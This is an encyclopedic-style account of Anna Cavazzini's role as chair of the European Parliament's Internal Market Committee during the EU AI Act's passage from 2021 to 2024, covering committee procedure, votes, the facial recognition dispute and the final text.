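# Anna Cavazzini as chair of the Internal Market Committee during the EU AI Act's passage through Parliament

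## The chair's office and the two committees in charge of the AI Act

Anna Cavazzini is a German Green member of the European Parliament and has chaired its Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) since October 2020. While she was chair, IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) jointly led Parliament's work on the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. Two other members, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, wrote Parliament's version of the law for the committees and negotiated it with the member states' governments. Cavazzini's own role in the law therefore depended a good deal on the powers of a committee chair.

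The European Commission presented the proposal on 21 April 2021. EU Monitor's *COM(2021)206* (2021) lists it under procedure number 2021/0106(COD). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had to agree on one text. The Commission's proposal graded the rules by risk. It would ban a few practices outright and allow high-risk systems on the market only if they met requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Certain other systems would be subject to transparency rules to protect the people who encounter them. The rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risks, according to Recital 14, which Parltrack's *Activities of Samira RAFAELA related to 2021/0106(COD)* reproduces with one member's changes included.

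### Cavazzini's route to the chair

Cavazzini entered Parliament in July 2019 after a series of jobs outside technology policy. She had advised the Green member Ska Keller, worked on development finance at the German Foreign Office, and spent a year at the United Nations in New York. She had then advised the campaign group Campact on trade policy and the aid agency Brot für die Welt on human rights.

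The chair of IMCO became vacant when Petra De Sutter, a Green, joined the Belgian government on 1 October 2020. The Greens/EFA group chose Cavazzini as its nominee on 14 October, and Agence Europe's *Greens/EFA group chooses Anna Cavazzini to head Committee on Internal Market* (2020) reported that nobody else had stood. The committee elected her by acclamation on 26 October, according to Agence Europe's *Anna Cavazzini elected Chair of European Parliament committee*.

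Cavazzini did not mention artificial intelligence in her statement that day. Greens/EFA's *Anna Cavazzini elected new Chair of IMCO committee* quotes her on product safety, repairable goods, the EU's climate programme and the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The omission means little, because the Commission's AI proposal was still six months off. She also left the AI Act out of the files she listed when IMCO re-elected her in early 2022, halfway through the parliamentary term. That omission means slightly more, because her committee by then had the task of leading on the Act. The news site IEU Monitoring quotes her naming the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, along with upcoming files on the circular economy and consumer protection.

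### What a chair does and what a rapporteur does

The European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023) divide the work on a bill between the committee's chair and a rapporteur. The chair convenes the committee's meetings and submits a draft agenda, which the members adopt or change. When a bill arrives, she proposes how to handle it. She can also call together the coordinators, one from each political group, who prepare the committee's decisions, including the choice of rapporteur.

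Under Rule 55, the member serving as rapporteur prepares the committee's report and presents it to the full Parliament on the committee's behalf. For a bill, the report consists mainly of amendments to the Commission's text. The chair has little control over the draft. She may propose a deadline for it, and she may delete the rapporteur's explanatory statement if it contradicts what the committee adopted. A chair can draft the amendments herself only under a simplified procedure for bills that meet no serious objection. Parliament did not use that procedure for the AI Act.

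A shadow rapporteur, not the committee chair, negotiates for a political group on a bill. Each group may appoint one to follow the report and look for compromises. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the proposal, names the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak as the Green shadow rapporteur in IMCO. She is therefore a better starting point than the chair for research on the Greens' negotiating line on the AI Act.

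The same separation applies in trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of a law. Under Rule 74, the rapporteur leads Parliament's negotiating team, and the chair of the committee responsible, or a vice-chair she chooses, presides over it. The Rules do not define the difference between leading and presiding, but the natural reading is that the rapporteur argues Parliament's case and decides what to offer, while the chair keeps order in the team and makes sure it follows the procedure. Both report back to the committee after each trilogue. The Rules give the chair no text of her own to defend, but she can still have influence because she is in the room and hears every offer.

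### The debate with Vestager, June 2021

Cavazzini made her earliest known statement on the AI Act six weeks after the proposal, at a debate with Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy. The European Parliament's *Minuti tal-laqgħa tal-Erbgħa, it-2 ta' Ġunju 2021* (2021), the Maltese version of the official minutes, records that the meeting ran from 16:30 to 18:12 on 2 June 2021. IMCO held it with the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), a temporary body without the right to give opinions on bills. LIBE took no part as a committee. Cavazzini co-chaired the meeting with Tudorache, then AIDA's chair and later one of the Act's two rapporteurs. Both made opening remarks, and Tudorache moderated the first round of questions.

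IEU Monitoring printed her remarks. She said the goals were to avoid fragmentation, so that goods and services could cross borders within a working digital single market, and to "protect our citizens while doing it". She spoke of AI's possible benefits for the climate, healthcare and the use of scarce resources, and asked for a system with "certified risk application", human oversight and enforcement tough enough to prevent discrimination. The phrase "certified risk application" is unclear, but she may have meant outside certification of risky uses.

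The same wording appeared in European Interest's *MEPs debate new "AI Act" with EC VP Margrethe Vestager*, which suggests that both sites copied a press release from Parliament. The quotations probably come from her opening remarks, which the minutes mention without recording what she said.

Her two goals were close to the Commission's. Recital 2 of the proposal, which the European Parliament (2023) reprinted in its report on the bill, warned that differing national rules could fragment the internal market and called for a consistent and high level of protection across the Union. Speaking as chair of a committee about to receive the file, Cavazzini did not ask for a new ban or criticise any article. Only her emphasis on enforcement sounds like a priority of her own. Although her committee was responsible for consumer protection, she referred to citizens and people rather than consumers. Other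 statements by her on AI and consumers from 2021 are hard to find.

### Seven months to settle the lead

In June 2021 IMCO was still provisionally the sole lead committee, and Benifei was its rapporteur. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported that by mid-October Parliament had not begun its negotiations on the bill because several other committees would not accept IMCO's sole leadership, and that an attempted solution seemed to have revived the dispute. The Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's president and the political group leaders, ended the dispute on the evening of 1 December by splitting the lead between IMCO and LIBE, Table.Media reported the next day.

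Seven months is long by Parliament's own standards. Under Rule 211, the dispute must reach the Conference of Committee Chairs within four weeks of Parliament announcing which committee has the bill, and the Conference of Presidents then has six weeks to decide. The announcement can come some time after the Commission's proposal. The rule also allows committee chairs to settle the allocation among themselves. It is unclear whether Cavazzini tried to do so or how hard she fought for IMCO's sole lead.

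The bill's legal basis was a strong reason for the two committees to share it. The Commission based most of the bill, which regulated AI as a product, on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market, which is IMCO's responsibility. But the bill also restricted police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in public places. The Commission based those rules on Article 16, which covers the protection of personal data. LIBE is responsible for both data protection and policing. The two committees later wanted to base the whole regulation on Article 16 as well, because so many AI systems process personal data.

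A similar dispute broke out in 2025 over amendments to the finished Act. It also ended with IMCO and LIBE in joint charge (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*).

### How two chairs share one file

The December 2021 arrangement is called the joint committee procedure and falls under Rule 58. The Conference of Presidents may use it only when a matter is of major importance and falls inseparably within the remit of several committees. The committees' rapporteurs write a single draft report, and the members of both committees debate it and vote on it together, as they did on 11 May 2023. Neither committee can use the powers of a lead committee alone, so IMCO could not, for example, have decided without LIBE to open negotiations with the Council.

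The chairs preside jointly. LIBE's chair was Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Social Democrat. He and Cavazzini opened the first joint meeting together on 25 January 2022, and both gave opening remarks, according to the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), the Finnish version of the minutes. Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022) reported that members then spent two and a half hours putting questions and doubts to Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for digital policy. The European Parliament's press release for the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), quoted Benifei and Tudorache but neither chair.

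A deputy can also fill the chair's seat. On 21 March 2022, López Aguilar and Maria Grapini, a vice-chair of IMCO standing in for Cavazzini, gave opening remarks (European Parliament, 2022). So only the minutes, and not her office alone, can prove that Cavazzini attended any particular meeting on the AI Act.

Rule 74 is written for a negotiating team with one chair and leaves open how two chairs should divide the task of presiding over trilogues. If the committees disagree about how to conduct the negotiations, the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs, who is outside the dispute, sets the arrangements.

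### The articles that went to other committees

IMCO and LIBE together did not control the whole text, because three other committees were associated committees under Rule 57, which gives a committee special rights over the parts of a bill in its field. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *KI-VO* (2023) lists the parts assigned to each committee. The article numbers are those of the 2021 proposal, and some differ in the final Act.

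| Committee | Rapporteur | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Affairs (JURI) | Axel Voss | Exclusive competence for 13 (information for users), 14 (human oversight), 52 (transparency of certain AI systems) and 69 (codes of conduct) |
| Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) | Eva Maydell | Exclusive competence for 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) and 55 (measures for small firms and start-ups) |
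| Culture and Education (CULT) | Marcel Kolaja | A share in 6 (classification of high-risk systems) |

When an associated committee has exclusive competence over an article, the lead committees must accept its amendments to that article without a vote. If they refuse, the associated committee can take the amendments directly to the full Parliament. Where competence is shared, the lead committees may vote an amendment down, but the associated committee can still bring it before the full Parliament. The committees on the environment and on transport also gave opinions on the AI Act, but without these rights.

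Human oversight was one of the few specific things Cavazzini had asked for in the debate with Vestager, but the article on it went to Voss and the Legal Affairs Committee rather than to the committee she chaired.

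## From the draft report to Parliament's negotiating mandate, 2022 to June 2023

Benifei and Tudorache finished their draft report on 20 April 2022, and the two committees debated it on 11 May. The 161-page draft, which the European Parliament (2022) issued under both committees' names, kept the Commission's grading by risk but widened the law's scope. Tudorache told members that a narrow definition of AI would leave some uses unsupervised. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’* includes among the additions to the high-risk list systems that political parties use to sway voters, those meant for children, and those able to write informative or scientific articles. The rapporteurs also wanted more liability for providers and easier redress.

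Several Social Democrats announced that they would propose a ban on biometric recognition in public spaces. Doubts came mainly from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). Axel Voss worried about holding back innovation, and Deirdre Clune said that industry and academics found some of the definitions hard to interpret.

By the next debate, on 30 June, members had tabled some 3,000 amendments. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that much of the discussion concerned a fundamental rights impact assessment, which would require an organisation to examine how a high-risk system might affect people's rights before using it. The Social Democrats and several other groups wanted this requirement, and Benifei called it a crucial omission from the Commission's proposal. The committees still disagreed on the definition of AI. Voss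 wanted to leave out certain static algorithms, while the Bulgarian Social Democrat Petar Vitanov wanted to cover as much as possible.

Cavazzini does not appear in either report. Her absence is weak evidence about her part in the meetings, because journalists mostly quote the people arguing over a text, and the chair's job is to call on them to speak.

### The vote that slipped

The political groups settled most of their differences over the following nine months. Mangin reported in *‘AI Act’, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* that they had aligned the definition of AI with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). On 29 March 2023 they also agreed that all users of high-risk systems would have to carry out an impact assessment. The committees planned to vote on 26 April.

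A week before that date, negotiators cancelled the political meeting that should have been decisive. Wallace (2023), in *AI Act talks in European Parliament will continue into May*, attributed this to slow progress at the technical level. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributes the vote's postponement to the new systems. Both explanations can be true. The Commission had designed its rules around a system's purpose, and ChatGPT had no single purpose. In May 2022 Tudorache had assured vendors of general-purpose systems that they would bear no regulatory burden. A year later he and his colleagues were writing duties for the models underlying such systems, and he admitted to the plenary that generative AI "took me by surprise and by storm".

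Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation* mentions that some members would have preferred a separate law on general-purpose AI. But the groups reached a deal on 27 April that kept the subject in the AI Act. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* cites a Parliament official as saying that every group would have to support the compromise and none could table alternative amendments. In June, the EPP and its opponents argued about what that promise covered.

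### What the committees changed

The definition decided which systems the law covered, so the choice of the OECD's wording affected the rest of the law. Tudorache defended that wording as a common vocabulary for democracies, including the United States.

The committees lengthened the list of high-risk systems but raised the threshold for counting as one. They added systems for influencing voters and the recommender systems of social media platforms with more than 45 million users. Faegre Drinker's *The AI Act Progresses Ahead With Approval of Key European Parliament Committees* explains that, under the compromise, a system in a listed category would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. In *AI Act*, the technology industry association CCIA welcomed the higher threshold, though it thought that other changes departed from the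 law's purpose. In the plenary debate, Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of The Left, objected that the threshold meant AI that helped decide who entered a school, got a job or lost one would no longer be high-risk automatically. She said she could think of no case where such a use was harmless.

The bans grew considerably. The Commission had proposed to forbid police to use live facial recognition in public spaces, with three exceptions, and the committees removed the exceptions. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, the press release on the committee vote, sets out the other prohibitions:

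- biometric identification from recordings, except to prosecute serious crimes and with a judge's authorisation;
- systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or political orientation;
- predictive policing based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour;
- emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education;
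- the indiscriminate collection of biometric data from social media or CCTV to build facial recognition databases.

The committees proposed separate rules for foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have to assess and reduce risks, meet design and environmental requirements, and enter their models in an EU database. Providers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that the output came from AI, design the models not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted training data. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* put the maximum fine for providers of foundation models at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Parliament's summary of the report, the committees also wanted an independent AI Office in Brussels to monitor foundation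 models and hold regular talks with their developers.

The changes that mattered most to consumers were those they could use themselves. People would be able to complain about an AI system and obtain an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affected their rights. Benifei told the plenary that the text also provided for a judicial remedy and for representation in collective actions, which are particularly useful to consumers because one customer's loss is often too small to justify going to court. The labelling of AI-generated content and the stricter rules for recommender systems would also have affected people's daily use of the internet.

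The bans did less for people as customers. The prohibition on emotion recognition, for instance, named police, borders, work and education, so it would not have covered a shop that read its customers' moods. Consumer groups were still largely pleased. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wrote in *MEPs push for improvement in AI legislation to protect consumers* (2023) that the committees had clearly improved the proposal and dealt with crucial issues that the member states had ignored in their December 2022 position. The German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) wanted more from the coming negotiations and called for strong rights against AI operators and independent audits in *AI strong consumer rights and protection needed* (2023).

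Cavazzini had asked in 2021 for human oversight and protection against discrimination, and both were among the six general principles that the committees added for all AI systems. Her requests alone do not show that the principles came from her, because the Commission's proposal already had an article on human oversight and members of several groups called for protection against discrimination.

### The committee vote of 11 May 2023

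IMCO and LIBE adopted the report a year to the day after their first debate on the draft. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 members in favour, 7 against and 12 abstaining. Cavazzini and the other ten Greens who took part voted in favour.

Parliament's press release and Agence Europe both gave 84 votes in favour, while Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) gave 83. The roll call is the better source because it names each member, and it lists 83 in favour. The press release matches the roll call on votes against and abstentions. It is unclear where the extra vote in favour came from.

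Support ranged from the Greens to parts of the far right. The conservative ECR group and the far-right Identity and Democracy group both split. Four members of The Left voted against and two abstained. Yet EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) that members of all seven political groups had agreed to the deal on the bans. Individual negotiators from The Left may have accepted those bans while the group's committee members found the whole text too weak.

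The committees held a separate vote on the biometric ban, which the EPP opposed. The rapporteurs had expected a close result, but the ban passed by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions. The EPP had 29 members in the final vote, so most of them cannot have voted against the ban. The published roll call covers only the final vote, so it does not show how Cavazzini voted on the ban. Her group had long campaigned for a ban on facial recognition, so she is unlikely to have opposed this one.

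Press coverage of the day includes no comment from Cavazzini. Parliament's press release quoted Benifei and Tudorache, and Agence Europe quoted her Czech group colleague Marcel Kolaja. The liberal negotiator Svenja Hahn commented in ALDE Party's *Svenja Hahn liberals make mark on AI Act*. Cavazzini may have commented on her website or social media. Being chair would not have prevented her from speaking, and Citeline's *EU Artificial Intelligence Final Text Confirmed By Parliament Committees* reported that she congratulated members, as chair, after their later vote on the final law.

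### The plenary debate of 13 June 2023

The full Parliament debated the report in Strasbourg on 13 June. The verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), contains no speech or written statement by Cavazzini.

Several members of her group spoke in the plenary debate, though she did not. Kim van Sparrentak spoke for the Greens and described a year and a half of work and hundreds of hours of negotiations. She highlighted the right to an explanation, the human rights assessment and the first reporting duties on AI's environmental impact. Sergey Lagodinsky, the group's shadow rapporteur in LIBE, defended the compromise as a balance between optimism and pessimism about technology. Alexandra Geese warned that generative models could flood public debate with disinformation, and Patrick Breyer spoke against biometric surveillance. Kolaja,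 rapporteur for the culture committee, told the plenary that systems that monitor students during exams would be on the high-risk list, as his committee had wanted.

The order of speakers helps to explain Cavazzini's absence. The two rapporteurs opened the debate, followed by the rapporteurs of other committees, the Commission and the speakers for the political groups. The chairs of IMCO and LIBE had no slot of their own. LIBE's chair, Juan Fernando López Aguilar, spoke only near the end, during "catch the eye", when members can ask for the floor. He described his committee's effort to make AI compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

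Cavazzini could therefore probably have asked to speak, even as chair. Her absence from the record fits the usual division of work, in which those who negotiated a text also defend it. Her absence is not evidence of how she ran the committee's meetings or what she told colleagues in private. The debate cannot serve as a source for her views on the AI Act, particularly on facial recognition, which took up much of the afternoon.

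Statements outside the chamber do not fill the gap. Greens/EFA celebrated the result the next day in *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), which quoted van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky, the group's two negotiators. News reports from May and June 2023 also quoted negotiators and group speakers.

### The dispute over live facial recognition

The EPP had lost on facial recognition in committee and tried again in plenary. It tabled amendments that would let police use the technology live in three situations: to find a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or identify criminals subject to a European arrest warrant (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023, *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). This was close to the Commission's original proposal.

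Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, used the example of a kidnapped child. He said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within the first three hours, so police should have every available tool immediately. Others in his group stressed safeguards. Pilar del Castillo Vera wanted a judge to authorise each use and a limit on its duration. Javier Zarzalejos complained that opponents kept bringing up China to end the discussion, when the EPP was talking about specific exceptions under the European rule of law. Exceptions also had some support outside the EPP. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian liberal who had abstained in committee, wrote that the law should restrict the technology rather than ban it completely, allowing its use with court permission in the gravest cases.

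Benifei replied that such cameras had no proven benefit for public safety but proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error, especially for women, people who are not white, and children. Vitanov added that people who wanted to hide from the cameras would find a way, so the innocent would suffer. Breyer said that biometric mass surveillance had never found a single terrorist and that up to 99% of its suspicions were false. He gave no source for either claim in his speech.

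Breyer also argued that courts are always looking for thousands of people, so an exception for wanted persons could keep the cameras running all the time. The system has to scan every face in a crowd to find one, so limiting the list of people police may search for does little for the privacy of everyone who walks past. Rob Rooken of the ECR group feared that the list would grow from terrorists and missing children to other suspects. Lagodinsky pointed to Russia, where police had used facial recognition to pick people out in the metro and arrest them for political reasons, also on the basis of criminal law.

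The EPP's case was strongest on urgency. Lenaers's figure shows that speed matters when a child disappears, but not that live facial recognition would find the child sooner, and the EPP's speakers named no case in which it had. The rapporteurs addressed only some of the emergencies. They pointed out that police could still search recordings after a serious crime if a judge agreed. That might help identify a kidnapper, but it could come too late for the child, and it would not help prevent an attack.

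The groups also argued about good faith. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported that the EPP's amendments came as a surprise because the group had already obtained the exception for searching recordings as part of the compromise. Lagodinsky asked the German EPP member Andreas Schwab whether it was right to stab his own rapporteur in the back. Schwab, who had abstained in committee, answered that his group had requested a separate vote there as well and had hidden nothing. His answer is fair up to a point, but new amendments in plenary are hard to reconcile with a deal that, as the Parliament official described it to Euractiv, ruled out alternatives.

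### The vote of 14 June 2023

The next day, Parliament upheld the full ban on live facial recognition by 335 votes to 235. It also voted 327 to 233 against an EPP recital stating that, in extraordinary circumstances, the benefits to society, and to children's safety in particular, could outweigh the risks. Benifei said afterwards that the EPP's attempt had failed completely and that it was better to respect pacts.

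However, Parliament rejected a proposed ban on automated behavioural surveillance, which looks for people who act unusually, by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023). Lagodinsky still called the bans that passed a big win for the Greens and said that none of them had been in the Commission's proposal. He overstated their novelty, because the Commission had already proposed to ban live facial recognition by police, with exceptions. Parliament removed those exceptions.

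Parliament adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric*. The size of the majority shows that many EPP members accepted the law even after losing on facial recognition. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023), list only Benifei and Tudorache as speakers and do not break the result down by member. Cavazzini probably voted in favour, given her vote in May and her group's delight at the outcome. At Tudorache's request, Parliament sent the file back to the committees for negotiations with the Council, and the first trilogue began that evening.

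## From the trilogues to the final vote, June 2023 to March 2024

The trilogue on the evening of 14 June 2023 probably did little more than open the negotiations. A week later Benifei confirmed that the first political talks would take place on 18 July, under the Spanish presidency of the Council. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue of its early partial* reports that he expected complex discussions. He wanted to defend Parliament's longer list of bans, have some rules, such as those on generative AI, apply early, and reach a deal before the end of the year, which would leave time for the remaining votes before the European elections of June 2024.

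EU Agenda lists further trilogues on 2–3 October and 24 October, and a last round that began on 6 December and ended with a deal on 8 December. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023) gives the length of the last round as 37 hours, as does Agence Europe. Three months later, Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, put it at 38 hours and told Parliament that no trilogue in the EU's history had lasted longer.

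### Who sat for Parliament

Benifei and Tudorache led Parliament's side, and the political groups' shadow rapporteurs negotiated alongside them. Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation, negotiated for the Council. In the plenary debate of 12 March 2024, Tudorache thanked the shadow rapporteurs for their part in the talks (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2024). Kim van Sparrentak, the Green shadow rapporteur in IMCO, attended the last round. She thanked the staff who had stayed with the negotiators for 38 hours, a length she called "ridiculous".

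There is no known record of whether Cavazzini presided over the trilogues, attended them or sent a deputy. The Rules allowed a deputy, and a vice-chair had already stood in for her at a committee meeting on the Act in 2022.

Petar Vitanov, the Social Democrats' speaker in the March debate, said that Parliament's meetings were "public and well documented" and that the Council owed citizens more openness. He was right about committee meetings and plenary debates, but trilogues are closed and Parliament's own negotiators sit in them, so an outsider cannot easily find out even who presided.

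After the deal, Benifei and Tudorache gave a press conference with Artigas and Breton, according to the European Parliament. Public comments by Cavazzini from those days are hard to find. The two Green negotiators gave their views on the deal in the March debate.

### What became of the bans

Parliament lost its full ban on live facial recognition in public spaces but kept several other bans, some in a narrower form. The table compares its June 2023 position with the result, as described by Baccini (2024) in *Innovation, transparency, and risk*.

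| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public spaces | Full ban | Ban with exceptions for police |
| Facial recognition in recordings | Ban, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's authorisation | Police may search for a particular person convicted or suspected of a serious crime |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education |
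| Predictive policing | Ban on systems based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour | Ban on some predictions about individuals |
| Use of biometric data to infer sensitive characteristics | Ban | Ban |
| Indiscriminate collection of facial images for databases | Ban | Ban |

The exceptions allow police to use live facial recognition to look for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific terrorist threat, or to find people suspected of certain crimes. Police need judicial authorisation, and each use must be limited in time and place.

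These exceptions are close to the EPP's rejected amendments of June 2023, but the list of targets is longer, as Rob Rooken had feared. The crimes on it include murder, rape, armed robbery and environmental crimes. The negotiators also accepted an emergency procedure that lets police use a high-risk system before it has passed its assessment.

Svenja Hahn, who negotiated for the liberal Renew group, told the plenary that Parliament could not get a ban past the member states but had secured important legal hurdles. Jean-Lin Lacapelle of the far-right Identity and Democracy group was glad that police could use AI to look for kidnapping victims and investigate terrorist threats. He also welcomed the failure of a proposal from the left to ban systems that predict irregular border crossings. Cornelia Ernst of The Left regretted that the proposal had failed and said that a long list of exceptions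 had hollowed out the ban on live facial recognition.

The Greens were divided over the law. Sergey Lagodinsky conceded that it was weaker than Parliament had wished, but called it much better than an "AI Wild West". He said indiscriminate mass surveillance was no longer possible. Patrick Breyer, from the same group, said the law set out in detail how to introduce a surveillance state. He pointed out that governments could still use AI to report unusual behaviour to the police, or to accuse people of lying when they spoke to officials.

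Lagodinsky's claim holds if mass surveillance means cameras that identify everyone, everywhere and all the time, because police now need a reason, a place and an end date. Breyer's objection is still serious, because a judge can limit where and when the cameras run but not whose faces they scan. Much depends on how readily judges grant permission and how large an area they allow.

### General-purpose models and the AI Office

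Parliament did better on general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal had no rules written for them, and Breton credited Parliament's negotiators with the idea of adding some.

In June 2023 Parliament wanted every provider of a foundation model to assess and reduce its risks. The final Act instead has transparency rules that require providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish summaries of their training material. Only powerful models that could have a systemic impact on the EU's market face stricter requirements.

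Breton defended the two levels as a way to control systemic risks without overburdening developers. The transparency duties also help smaller companies that build products on someone else's model, because they need to know what they are buying. Hahn had made a similar point in December, when she called the agreement on general-purpose AI extremely important for European companies that want to build safe systems (Renew Europe, 2023).

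Van Sparrentak would have preferred mandatory testing for all large language models and image generators. Her objection has some force, since less powerful models can also produce discriminatory answers or convincing fake pictures. The high-risk rules can still apply to a smaller model, for instance when a company builds it into a recruitment tool, but they do not cover every use. The two levels make most sense for dangers that grow with a model's capabilities.

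Parliament had also asked for an independent AI Office, but the one the Commission set up in January 2024 was part of Breton's department. LIBE's chair, Juan Fernando López Aguilar, said he hoped the office would be the first step towards a European agency that could impose sanctions on the technology giants.

### High-risk systems and consumer rights

The final Act keeps a version of Parliament's threshold for high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system in a listed category does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. In June 2023, Kateřina Konečná had objected that AI used to hire or dismiss people could escape the rules. The profiling rule addresses part of her objection, because software that ranks job applicants will usually profile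 them.

The negotiators kept systems for influencing voters on the high-risk list but removed the recommender systems of large social media platforms. They also kept the fundamental rights impact assessment, but not for all users of high-risk systems. Article 27 of the final Act requires it mainly of public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, but also of businesses that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

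The complaint rights that Parliament had wanted for consumers also stayed in the final text. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation. The text that the European Parliament (2024) adopted also amends Directive 2020/1828, the EU's law on collective actions by consumers, so consumer organisations can use that law when a company's breach of the AI Act harms many customers. These provisions matter to IMCO's consumer work, but there is no sign that Cavazzini negotiated any of them herself.

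A company that uses a banned system can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for breaching the Act's other obligations is €15 million or 3%, more than Parliament had proposed for providers of foundation models.

Benifei also got some of the early start he had wanted in June. The bans would apply six months after the law entered into force, the rules on general-purpose models after twelve months, and most other rules after two years. Companies could also join the AI Pact, a voluntary promise to follow the main rules early. Breton told the plenary in March that more than 350 organisations had signed up.

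### The committee vote of 13 February 2024

The deal still needed the member states' approval, which was uncertain for a while. France and Germany had pressed for looser rules, and Clark (2024), in *EU’s AI Act passes crucial parliament vote*, mentions doubts about whether they would support the text. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* adds that Italy and Austria had concerns, and that Austria sent the other governments a statement about data protection. The member states' ambassadors nevertheless approved the agreement on 2 February.

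IMCO and LIBE voted next, on 13 February, with 71 votes in favour, 8 against and 7 abstentions. Parliament's press release gives the same count, so this result is not in doubt, unlike the May 2023 count. Cavazzini afterwards described the majority as "overwhelming", which was fair, since about 83% of the members who took part voted in favour. That was slightly more than the 81% who had supported Parliament's opening position nine months earlier.

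This is Cavazzini's clearest known public statement on the Act from the period between the trilogues and the final vote. She was speaking as chair, about the size of the majority rather than the merits of the law. Citeline also quotes the words "first AI Act in the world", which probably come from her congratulations to the committees. She said nothing there about facial recognition or general-purpose models, two subjects on which members of her own group disagreed with parts of the deal.

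Baccini (2024), in *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, quotes the rapporteur Benifei's call to move on to implementation, both to protect citizens and to build a strong digital single market. The other rapporteur, Tudorache, joked about the December negotiations that "we did not deserve to suffer so much". Baccini expected the full Parliament to vote in April, but it voted in March.

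### The plenary debate and vote of March 2024

Cavazzini did not speak in the debate of 12 March or submit a written statement. As in June 2023, the committee chairs had no speaking slot of their own. López Aguilar again spoke near the end, when five members who had asked for the floor were allowed a turn. Many others had asked, and the Irish EPP member Seán Kelly protested that he had waited through the whole debate for nothing. The debate therefore does not show whether Cavazzini was absent, chose not to speak or asked without success.

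Van Sparrentak spoke for the Greens and called the vote a "revolutionary step". She said the Act would stop governments from classifying anyone as a criminal or a fraudster purely on the basis of a calculation. The Act would also, she said, give people answers about certain government decisions, where previously they might have received only an automated refusal. She was proud of the limits on predictive policing and facial recognition but wanted stronger bans and binding environmental standards.

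Konečná rejected the AI Act because it allowed biometric surveillance, and said it was better to be second than to tell the world that spying on citizens was acceptable. Clara Ponsatí, an independent Catalan member, argued that no government should have such power. She said that Spain had already spied on Catalans with Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over phones, and that the EU institutions had shown no interest.

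Axel Voss was more worried about business. He said the law would suit a leading AI nation, which the EU was not, and warned against turning the EU into the world's parking-ticket office. He wanted quick guidelines on unclear passages, fewer overlaps with other laws and a lot of help for small companies. Hahn also feared that large technology companies would cope with the bureaucracy more easily than small ones. Both concerns came up again when the EU reopened the Act.

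Parliament approved the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The figures in Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024) match those in Parliament's official summary. Votes for and against had both increased since June 2023, while abstentions had fallen by almost half.

Cavazzini probably voted in favour. She had supported Parliament's opening position in committee, and Greens/EFA (2024) welcomed the final law as a historic step. This does not prove how she voted, because the group's members did not all agree and Breyer had called for a "no" vote the day before. The roll call lists votes by name and is the source to cite for hers.

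### Implementation and the amendments of 2026

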